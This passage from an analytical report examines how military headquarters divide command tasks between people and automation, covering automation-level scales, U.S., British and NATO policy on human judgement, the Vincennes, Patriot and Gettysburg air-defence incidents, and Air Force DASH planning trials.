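7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if its program calls for it.
10. The computer decides and acts without reference to the person.

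Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when nobody answers. Suppose the software in the river example recommends rockets, but the commander is on the radio to another unit and doesn't respond. At level 5 the rockets stay in their launchers, while at level 6 they fire when the veto period runs out. Level 5 therefore has a person in the loop, and from level 6 upwards the person is on the loop at best.

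A single level of automation poorly describes a headquarters where software merges the reports and an officer picks the target. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore applied levels separately to four types of work: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and acting on it. The ten levels fit the last two types best. For the first two, a higher level means that software filters or condenses more of the information before a person sees it, as when a map shows one symbol in place of three reports.

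The table places five command tasks on this grid, using Sheridan and Verplank's numbers where they fit. The placements are approximate because two headquarters can set up the same software differently.

| Command task | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Selecting a decision | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics reports | High: reads stock databases | High: adds up stocks and forecasts shortages | 4: drafts a resupply request | 5: sends the request once an officer approves |
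| Track fusion | High: takes in every sensor report | High: merges reports of the same object | 7 for clear matches, 4 for doubtful ones | 7: updates the shared map |
| Tasking of sensors | High: follows fuel, weather and coverage | Medium: finds gaps and predicts movement | 4 to 6: proposes where a drone looks next | 5 to 7: sends the drone, which flies the route itself |
| Strike planning | High: gathers imagery and intercepts | Medium: estimates effects, while analysts judge identity | 3 or 4: ranks a few options | 5: transmits orders after approval |
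| Missile interception | High: searches and tracks by radar | High: predicts the point of impact | 4 to 7, depending on the mode | 5 to 7, depending on the mode |

Software handles much of the work in the first two columns of every row, and the rows differ mainly in the third. Parasuraman and his co-authors recommended roughly this pattern for air traffic control. They accepted high levels of automation for handling information if the software was reliable, but held that in any risky situation the software should at most suggest a preferred option. One of their reasons was that higher levels of decision automation can reduce people's awareness of events.

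Analysis and choice overlap more than the columns suggest. If software labels trucks as a bridging company, and the commander has already put bridging equipment at the top of the priority list, the label largely determines the target. A headquarters can truthfully report level 4 for strike planning even though a classifier's labels determine the target in most cases.

Some military advisers would drop the levels altogether. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed studies of "levels of autonomy" in 2012 and found them little help in design. It wanted designers to ask which decisions to hand over at which echelon and in which phase of a mission. Human-factors researchers such as David Woods add that a machine never simply replaces a person at one step, because the person's remaining job changes. An officer who no longer plots positions must now watch for bad merges,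 and the scale doesn't cover that work. The four-part grid addresses the Board's objection better than it addresses Woods's. It is still useful for stating exactly what a headquarters has handed over, but choosing a level requires other criteria.

### What makes a task suitable for delegation

Officers most often cite time as the criterion for giving a task to a machine. A missile skimming the sea at 300 metres a second reaches a ship 90 seconds after the ship's radar first detects it at 27 kilometres. If the crew takes 40 seconds to agree on what it is and 30 more to get permission to fire, the interceptor has 20 seconds left to launch and reach it. But a warehouse will usually still be there in an hour, and much of the pressure to strike it quickly comes from the headquarters' own schedule. It therefore makes sense to ask who set the deadline before treating it as a reason to remove a person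 from the decision.

When deciding which tasks to give to machines, it matters how much harm an error would do and whether anyone could reverse it. A drone that searches the wrong valley wastes an hour. If software merges two tracks by mistake, an analyst can separate them, provided nobody has already fired on the merged track. A logistics error may be irreversible even if another lorry can go out the next day, because a battery without shells during an attack may be destroyed before then.

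Some outputs take far less work to check than to produce. An officer can confirm fairly quickly that a proposed pairing of forty batteries with forty targets respects every limit on range and ammunition, but could not realistically find a good pairing by hand. Confirming that the pairing is the best one is much harder. Checking that a building is still a barracks may also require fresh imagery and take as long as the original judgement. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that policymakers should ask whether anyone can audit a system's decisions afterwards, not just how autonomous it is (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An audit cannot undo a strike on the wrong building, but it is how a headquarters learns its real error rate.

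That error rate holds only for conditions like those in which testers measured it. Chapa also told the hearing that relatively small changes in input can substantially change the output of statistical AI. A classifier that did well on summer imagery of trucks in the open may do much worse on trucks under snow or netting, and an enemy has good reason to hide its trucks under netting. Staff need to know which conditions the testers covered, and they need some way to notice when wartime conditions differ from those.

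The criteria often conflict. Navies delegate interception to machines even though a mistake is irreversible and can kill an aircrew, because there is little time to act and few other things look like a fast object diving at a ship. The second reason weakens as more friendly aircraft operate nearby. Deliberate strike planning is poorly suited to full delegation by nearly every criterion, because there is usually time for people to decide, errors are permanent, checking is laborious and the enemy changes the conditions on purpose.

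### An illustrative rule

It's possible to put most of this into one inequality. Let *m* be the machine's error rate when nobody checks it, *h* the error rate that remains after a person checks, *C* the cost of one error, and *D* the cost of the delay that checking causes, including the staff's time. Then a headquarters should delegate if

(m − h) × C < D.

In an invented example, a machine is wrong 5% of the time, a human check reduces this to 2%, and each error does 100 units of harm. The check then prevents an average of (0.05 − 0.02) × 100 = 3 units of harm per decision. The headquarters should keep the check if waiting for it does 1 unit of harm, but delegate the decision to the machine if waiting does 10. Missile interception is clearly a case for delegation, because a delay can lose the ship.

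A gap of three percentage points sounds small, but volume matters. At 340 targets a day, roughly the average that American forces reached with Maven's help in Iran, it would mean about ten additional errors daily. (Maven's own error rates may be quite different.)

The rule does not settle whether to delegate when people disagree about the harms. Suppose the delay does 10 units of harm. One officer puts the harm of a mistaken strike at 100, counting the wasted rockets and the warning to the enemy. Another puts it at 1,000, because the dead may be civilians and an ally may close its airspace in response. The first officer values the check at 3 units and would delegate, while the second values it at 30 and would not. Arithmetic cannot resolve this difference in values, but the staff can work out the break-even harm, 10 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 333, and ask the commander to judge openly whether a mistaken strike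 is worse than that.

Another failure occurs when a headquarters judges a check by its results when officers are rushed. Suppose a careful check adds two minutes, counted as 2 units of delay, and cuts errors from 5% to 2%, a benefit of 3 units. The check is worth keeping. If the queue then grows until each officer has only fifteen seconds per target, the delay drops to 0.25 units, but the officers catch almost nothing. The error rate falls only to 4.9%, a benefit of 0.1 units. By the rule, the headquarters should remove the fifteen-second check, but a two-minute check would still be worth having if there were more reviewers or fewer targets for each. A headquarters that doesn't distinguish between the two can overload its reviewers and then use their poor results to justify removing them.

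Another problem is that *m* and *h* come from tests. If jamming and camouflage raise the machine's error rate to 15% and the checked rate to 6%, the same check is worth 9 units, three times as much as before. In a real operation, the staff may not know that the rates have changed until well afterwards. I would use the inequality to find out what a staff is assuming, not to make the decision.

### Changing the division of work during an operation

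Crews can train with a fixed division of work between people and machines, testers can cover it, and everyone knows who does what. However, the best division may change as conditions change during a battle. One that suits busy periods leaves people with little to do in quiet ones, while one designed for quiet periods overloads them during an attack.

Adaptive automation shifts tasks between person and machine according to workload. The trigger can be the number of tracks on the screen, a fall in the operator's performance, or physical signs such as heart rate and brain activity. Researchers at the Dutch institute TNO designed a version for naval combat systems that divides the work by object: as the load rises, the software takes over tracks that look like ordinary airliners and leaves the suspicious ones to the operator. In a 2009 experiment, Parasuraman, Keryl Cosenzo and Ewart de Visser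 had volunteers supervise several simulated uncrewed vehicles. Those who were given automated target recognition when they began to miss changes on the map had better situational awareness and lower workload than those who worked by hand.

The machine reassigns tasks between itself and the operator when the operator has the least attention to spare. An officer who does not notice the switch may believe that the software is handling a contact it has just handed back, or may duplicate the software's work. If the trigger for reassignment is too sensitive, tasks go back and forth between the two.

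Christopher Miller and Parasuraman proposed in 2007 that the person should make the switch by calling a "play", as an American football team does. Planners write each play in advance, with its steps, its limits and the points at which the software must request approval. At the river, a commander might call a play named "watch crossing". Two drones then take turns overhead, the software updates the track automatically, a battery stays loaded and within range, and nothing fires without approval. One short order sets a different level of automation for each step, and the commander knows those levels. Armies already use battle drills this way, so soldiers should need little explanation of the idea.

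An earlier set of experiments used RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag between teams of robots. People who could both call plays and steer individual robots generally did better than people who could do only one of these. The result is encouraging, but the game was simple and had few consequences, so it is weak evidence about a division headquarters. Plays take time to choose, and an enemy may do something no play covers. Plays still look like a better default than automatic switching for command work, because the many people in a headquarters all need to know who is doing what. Automatic switching makes more sense for a single operator at a console whose workload can double in seconds.

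### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Militaries limit which tasks designers can give to machines. The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced the 2012 version. It keeps the earlier requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever a weapon uses force.

The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself once someone switches it on. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a weapon that fires unless someone vetoes it is therefore already autonomous, even if a sailor is watching it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons.

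Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must both go through realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts. They must keep an engagement within the time and area the commander intended; if they can't, they must stop or request further instructions. Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon's status and switch its functions on and off. Senior officials must also review autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised systems that defend crewed ships or bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

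It is hard to tell from outside how strict this is in practice. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that, as of March 2019, the Pentagon had not required any weapon to go through the senior review, and that it later declined to discuss particular weapons. The classification also depends partly on intention. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons that can act autonomously are classed as semi-autonomous only because of policy. A commander could change how such a weapon operates without an engineer modifying it.

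The 2023 revision was modest, and officials described it as a clarification, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). A larger change may be coming. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year after that. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that people can monitor and correct, but it does not set a level of human control over the use of force.

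No updated text appears to have become public by early December 2026. On 16 September, after the deadline, Oliverio still cited the 2023 version as the rule in force. The law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Some legislators could therefore learn of a revision before the public does. One critic quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) warned that the executive can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a directive without asking Congress.

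The Pentagon is building a command to use these weapons. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial capability. The four-star headquarters would bring together the services' scattered drone efforts.

### The gap around decision support

Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems. If Maven recommends a target and an officer approves a missile strike on it, the missile comes under the directive but the software that found the target generally does not. The directive's testing and senior review therefore don't apply to the kind of work most military AI now does. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may describe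 current practice, but the directive doesn't require it and has a procedure for approving weapons that operate without a human in the loop.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that readers of the directive focus on the drone or missile and overlook the software that assigns its targets. It would extend the definition to any agent, including command software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That would cover an orchestrator that sends drones to attack on its own. Read literally, it would not cover a system that sends every recommendation to an officer for approval, although the paper also says that the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. Whether such a system is covered matters a great deal if the officer has only fifteen seconds to decide.

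The US Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS, but does not explain what that judgement would involve in planning. The Senate committee was more specific about autonomous weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* lists supervision by operators, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, fail-safe mechanisms, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. A House proposal would add governance of decision-support software, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* links the proposal to the use of such software to plan strikes in Iran.

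These bills would not necessarily slow delegation. Another proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), would make it policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable, subject to conditions. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about an update because he expects the military to want reliable weapons. He thought it would be useful, though, for Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

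### British and NATO policy

Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, issued in November 2024, covers AI across defence rather than weapons alone, so it applies to decision-support software. It calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to a comparison of allied rules on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site. A 2022 British policy refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", and rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without such involvement.

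NATO's principles, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, also apply to military AI generally. They call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care," clear human responsibility, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that does not behave as intended. They do not require a senior review like the Pentagon's, and member states keep their own procedures.

British and NATO policy covers the planning software that the American Directive 3000.09 leaves out, but the directive has a more concrete procedure for the weapons it covers. All of these policies rely on the word "appropriate" or a similar term. Because the term is vague, one policy can cover both a ship's gun and a logistics forecast, but two allies in the same headquarters can also agree to the same principle and set the same software to different levels.

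### Wider or narrower delegation

CSIS makes a strong case for giving machines more autonomy. A typical first-person-view drone strike in Ukraine takes three to six people, and CSIS sees no way to run drones in very large numbers with crews of that size. Remote control also depends on a link that jamming, terrain or distance can cut, so a weapon that must wait for instructions may fail. CSIS adds that forces that experiment in combat learn faster than forces that deliberate. Its example is weaker than its argument, because it says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems but also that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone.

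Advocates can also point out that people make terrible mistakes unaided. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger, argues for human judgement, though the essay's title describes such a mistake. The fair comparison is between the machine's errors and those of a person working with it, so the inequality above uses both rates.

Critics of wider delegation doubt that people contribute as much to these decisions as officials claim. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told the September hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" and argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. If so, some headquarters have already delegated more than their procedures show, and officially delegating more would remove a human check that they should repair instead.

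Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised a more military objection in a letter to Hegseth. An enemy might manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing an incident, and the host country might then restrict American bases or overflight. Gallego asked how the revised directive would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations as well as by weapons. He also warned that weakening the existing reviews would put civilians at risk (DefenseScoop, 2026). A battery commander would probably leave these harms out of *C*, since they fall on other people.

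The two camps are partly talking about different tasks. In CSIS's account of a drone strike, the crew includes pilots, an operator watching the sensors, an engineer preparing the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. Software that flew the drones, kept them from colliding and watched the sensors would save much of that labour while leaving the decision to the commander. Jamming would still be a problem, because it can block the commander's approval as well as the pilot's control. For missions where the link may be jammed, a force has to choose between approving the target before launch, accepting that some drones will return or crash without attacking, and letting the machine decide.

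## What automated air and missile defence has shown

Armed forces handed air and missile defence to machines before any other part of command. The main American systems, Aegis at sea and Patriot on land, entered service in the 1980s and have fought in several wars. They have stopped missiles that no crew could have stopped by hand. Their crews have also shot down an airliner and three friendly military jets. Each loss led to an inquiry, and these inquiries provide unusually good evidence of what the software displayed and what its users believed.

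### Deciding before the attack

The ballistic missiles that Iraq fired in 2003 had a range of about 150 kilometres, so they flew for roughly three minutes. A battery's radar covers only part of the flight, and in that time the defenders must detect the missile, predict where it will land, choose a launcher and calculate where an interceptor can meet it. People can decide beforehand which places deserve protection, but they cannot make these calculations fast enough, especially for several missiles at once.

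Crews therefore make many of their decisions in advance. On Aegis, which links a ship's radar, computers, displays and missiles, they use doctrine statements, rules that they can switch on or off. A statement might label as hostile any track in a given sector that is low, fast, heading for the ship and not answering its IFF (identification friend or foe) query. The query is a radio signal that prompts an aircraft's transponder to reply with a code. Patriot has modes that do much the same. The table follows the comparison of the two systems in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET paper by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024).

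| What the software does | Aegis | Patriot | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays tracks | Manual identification | Manual identification | Identifies each track and decides whether to fire |
| Assigns identities | IFF and identification doctrine | Automatic identification mode | Checks identities and decides whether to fire |
| Picks out threats | Auto SM doctrine | Semiautomatic engagement mode | Orders each launch |
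| Fires at threats within set limits | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode | Watches, and can halt an engagement |

Aegis also has a drop-track doctrine, which removes tracks that meet preset criteria for clutter, such as weather. The doctrine does not fire weapons, but the crew never sees the tracks it removes.

In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) call keeping a person in the loop "management by consent" and keeping one on the loop "management by exception". They prefer management by consent whenever there is time for it, because it keeps the operator engaged.

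### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The airliner was 27 minutes late, and its normal route to Dubai took it towards the ship. Seven minutes after take-off, the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

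In *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry reconstructed the flight from the ship's data tapes. The tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily to 13,500 feet inside its airway, at about 380 knots, and replying to IFF throughout in the mode that airliners use.

The crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving at them. They identified it as an F-14 from a brief IFF reply in a military mode, with a code the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The operator had aimed the IFF query at the airport, and its range setting did not follow the airliner automatically, so the reply may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground. A crew member then labelled the track "F-14" on the ship's large display. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, and the captain,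 Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him.

The error about altitude is stranger, because the crew's consoles should have shown the aircraft climbing. In the last minute or so, a petty officer reported over the internal circuit that it was descending, and by the end he was shouting. His own console should have shown otherwise, as should that of the officer who passed the reports to Rogers. That officer did not look, and later explained that he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. The four large screens in front of the senior officers could not show altitude in real time. To see whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to read a number on a small display, remember it and read it again.

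Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that people who are sure what is happening may misperceive whatever contradicts it. Later analysts have also suggested that the crew simply confused two track numbers, though Fogarty did not reach that conclusion. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474, then changed to 4131 when the two ships' tracks were reconciled, and the old number later belonged to another aircraft 110 nautical miles away. An operator on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds during the engagement. The crew's recollections are a further problem, because several recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet before launch, but the system recorded that height only after the missiles had hit.

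Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. He also judged that Rogers had acted prudently given what his crew told him. The two officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought that the last report that the aircraft was descending "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought it unlikely to have determined Rogers's decision, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked, this one was closing and hadn't answered any warnings, and Rogers had very little time.

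If Crowe was right, a better altitude display might not have saved the airliner, though he still recommended one. Some evidence contradicts his view that the situation left little choice. The captain of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, saw the same aircraft and judged it no threat. His position was easier, since the aircraft wasn't heading for his ship and he wasn't in a gun battle, but he also considered that it was emitting no radar signals and that F-14s had limited ability to attack ships.

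Kahn and her co-authors write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, but according to Crowe, it could not identify types of aircraft and left that to human judgement. The system displayed evidence that pointed towards an airliner, and the crew had to put it together. The crew's version of events also went up the chain of command. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving and outside its air corridor.

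### The Patriot shootings in Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot software itself twice misidentified friendly aircraft as missiles. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew, after the software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. On 2 April Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. In another incident, a Patriot radar tracked an American fighter, whose pilot mistook the radar for an enemy system and fired on it.

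The Defense Science Board (2005) found three main shortfalls. First, the military IFF mode "performed very poorly", as it already had in many exercises. Second, the air defence systems shared much less information than commanders assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot's procedures, displays and software were suited to heavy missile attacks, in which a largely automatic system makes sense. The Army had prepared for such attacks and had trained operators to trust the software. In Iraq, however, there were nine ballistic missiles to engage and about 41,000 coalition flights.

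That ratio makes even a very accurate classifier dangerous. Suppose the software mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile and detects every real missile. Over the campaign it would raise about four false alarms and nine genuine ones, so nearly a third of the objects it identified as missiles would be friendly aircraft. In an exercise with nine missiles and a hundred friendly flights, the same software would almost certainly make no mistakes.

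Britain's inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found that the battery's rules for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The aircraft's IFF had probably failed, and the battery was working without its full communications equipment. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They trusted the rules and had few means of checking them.

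John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the Army for more than three decades, studied the crews after the shootings. He blamed training that drilled operators in fixed responses and left them poorly prepared to judge when the system was wrong. In his view, a highly automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. The CSET comparison supports this. In some of the incidents, Patriot was in semiautomatic mode, which formally kept a human in the loop, and a person approved the engagement.

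The Board recommended more operator control, which would require new software, new displays and different training. More control would also slow the defence during a heavy missile attack, because every approval takes time. The Board expected future wars to mix aircraft and missiles more than the war in Iraq had.

### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was directing air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The carrier's jets had struck Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis had replied with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Americans expected. As the last jets came in to land, the Gettysburg misidentified two F/A-18s as cruise missiles and fired at both. The crew of one jet ejected before a missile hit it, and the other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet.

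Much of the equipment that should have prevented this was faulty. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes intermittent IFF failures and repeated losses of Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar. According to The Washington Times (2025), the watch had changed as the jets returned, and the new operators did not know that IFF had failed. They therefore took the lack of a friendly reply as a sign that an aircraft was not friendly.

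The crew also believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. The planners had not sent their air defence brief to all the units involved. They had then reassigned several strike jets to defend the group, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators described the crew's confidence in IFF and Link 16 as "expectation and false belief". The carrier group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on a track that the cruiser had called a missile, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Even so, the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

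Investigators mainly blamed the cruiser's captain, whose decision they called "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense (2025). They also faulted others in the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too much on the ship's technology. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), gives more weight to organisational problems: too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not challenge the decision hard enough. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group.

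Officers told The War Zone that the IFF fault also affected other ships, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. The blame therefore does not lie with the captain alone. A more careful captain might have held fire that night, but other ships would still have had the fault.

### Doctrine and training

Patriot and Aegis have similar automatic functions, but the Army and the Navy have used them differently. Kahn and colleagues attribute this to doctrine, training and organisation, and describe the Army's approach as biased towards the system and the Navy's as biased towards the human. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and Army training rewarded quick reactions. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify a track, even when the software could do it, and a 1991 training manual warned them that IFF might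 be malfunctioning.

The comparison is useful, but it rests on few accidents, and the two systems had different jobs. Patriot's main task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, which leave less time for discussion than most aircraft do. Patriot crews also had reason to trust their system more than its record justified. CSET refers to "consistent success" in the 1991 Gulf War, but Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) reports that the Army first claimed 45 interceptions out of 47, then lowered its estimate to 79% over Saudi Arabia and 40% over Israel. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviewed the technical dispute, which was still going on eight years after the war.

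The Gettysburg shooting, a month after the CSET paper came out, complicates the comparison further because a Navy crew with the kind of human-centred organisation the paper describes relied too much on its equipment. The 1991 manual also included a rule that sailors who were short of time and could not get the correct IFF response "must assume that the contact is an enemy". That is reasonable if IFF works, but when IFF fails, the rule can lead a crew to fire on a returning friendly jet.

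Telling crews to trust the machine less would not have helped in every case. It might have saved the Tornado, but the crew of the Vincennes needed to look at their consoles and believe what they saw. In both cases, nobody checked a belief against a second source while there was still time. On the Gettysburg, knowing that IFF was broken would probably have helped the crew more than any general attitude to automation.

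### The missiles that crews stopped

A year before the Vincennes shot down the airliner, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Stark had a Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, but the crew had left it on standby. American commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for an attacker to fire first. Holding fire can also kill people, and Rogers knew about the Stark when he decided to fire.

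The destroyer USS Gravely came close to a similar disaster in January 2024, when a Houthi cruise missile got within about a mile before the ship's Phalanx shot it down. At 300 metres a second, the missile was about five seconds from impact. No sailor could have aimed a gun by hand in that time, and a request for approval would have used up most of it.

The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times by the end of 2024, according to Air Force Times, but had not hit an American warship. In Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight as confirmed successes and the ninth as probable, and none of the missiles did any damage.

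The Iraqi figures need qualification. *Patriots hold your applause* (2003) reports that Victoria Samson, an analyst at the Center for Defense Information, objected that these missiles were slower and easier targets than the Scuds of 1991, and that Patriot could not handle Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* adds that the Army did not fully explain why Patriot failed to target several other Iraqi missiles. Even so, Patriot could not have intercepted any missiles without automated tracking and guidance.

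These successes are stronger evidence for automating detection and aiming than for removing human approval. Software can calculate an interception while a person orders the launch, and crews have destroyed many missiles that way. The case for firing without approval is strongest in the last seconds before impact, as with the Gravely, or when so many missiles arrive together that people cannot approve each launch. It is much weaker for a single unidentified aircraft several minutes away.

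### From a radar screen to a headquarters

An air defence track consists mostly of a position, a speed, an altitude and an IFF reply. A ballistic missile also follows a path that few other objects follow, so engineers can write a fairly precise rule for recognising one. Even so, the rule misidentified an F/A-18 as a missile. AI-supported headquarters deal with a much wider mixture of imagery, intercepts and text, and often need to know what people are doing or intend to do. No one can be as confident in a rule for deciding whether a building is still a barracks. A good interception record is therefore weak evidence that software can choose targets on the ground.

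Headquarters usually have more time than air defence crews, unless they set themselves too fast a pace. A staff officer who doubts a target can often request another image, which the captain of the Vincennes could not do.

Air defence crews also learn of their mistakes sooner than headquarters staff do. When a crew shoots down a friendly jet, an inquiry begins within days. If a headquarters strikes the wrong building, it may not find out for months, if ever, and its staff may go on trusting the software in the meantime. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) points out, in connection with the war against Iran, that people making AI-supported decisions may rely too much on algorithms or reject them too soon.

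The mismatch between training and war is also a risk for headquarters. Patriot's designers expected many missiles and few friendly aircraft. A headquarters could make the same mistake by testing software on imagery full of military vehicles and then using it in a city where nearly every vehicle is civilian. A headquarters staff can also miss a broken data feed because of a shift change, as the Gettysburg's crew missed the IFF failure.

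*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely set once a system is in the field, so officials should examine them before awarding a contract. The large screens on the Vincennes support this view, since they did not show altitude and training could not change that. But the Patriot and Aegis comparison suggests that training and default modes also matter, and the Navy has corrected Aegis software on ships already in service. Early review seems worthwhile mainly because later fixes tend to come after an accident.

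Good records would make those fixes easier. The Vincennes tapes recorded what the radar measured and which buttons many of the operators pressed. Without them, investigators would have had to rely mostly on the crew's mistaken memories. But the system kept no recoverable data on what Rogers and his two senior advisers did at their consoles. A headquarters that logs only the recommendation and the approval would likewise be unable to tell afterwards whether the person who approved a strike had opened the evidence.

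## Tests of machine-generated plans

Planning software does not yet have a record of detailed accident inquiries like those on air defence crews, so the best public evidence about it comes from trials, mainly the US Air Force's DASH events in Las Vegas. In these two-week events, air battle managers, who direct aircraft and match them to targets, work first without the new software and then with it. Officials have announced large gains in speed but have said less about the quality of the plans, and they don't appear to have published any measurements of how well the battle managers understood the battle.

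### How much faster?

For DASH 1, in April 2025, four companies and a team of military programmers wrote software that suggested which actions towards a given unit were possible, permitted and desirable. These actions could include strikes, rescues and resupply flights. The official release, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), reports that American and Canadian battle managers made decisions seven times as fast with the software. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with a similar error rate.

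The release gives no baseline time, error rate or number of participants. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that the staff ran one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Part of the gain may therefore have come from practice. Practice alone is unlikely to explain a seven-fold difference, but the Air Force could have measured its effect by having half the crews use the software first.

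In July 2025, DASH 2 tested software that matches weapons and aircraft to targets. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that runs the DASH series, told reporters that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from these figures that the software was about 400 times as fast, producing one plan every 0.8 seconds compared with one every 5.3 minutes for people.

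Ohlund, the team's director, gave a much smaller figure. He told DefenseScoop that the software made recommendations 16 times as fast as people and produced 30 times as many solutions (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, 2025). One of the battle managers remembered the manual process taking about 10 minutes, not 16. All these figures could be correct if they come from different runs, or if one measures the time to a first recommendation and another the time to a full set of plans. The Air Force hasn't explained the difference, and a journalist calculated the most quoted figure, 400, from one general's rounded numbers.

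### The disagreement about accuracy in DASH 2

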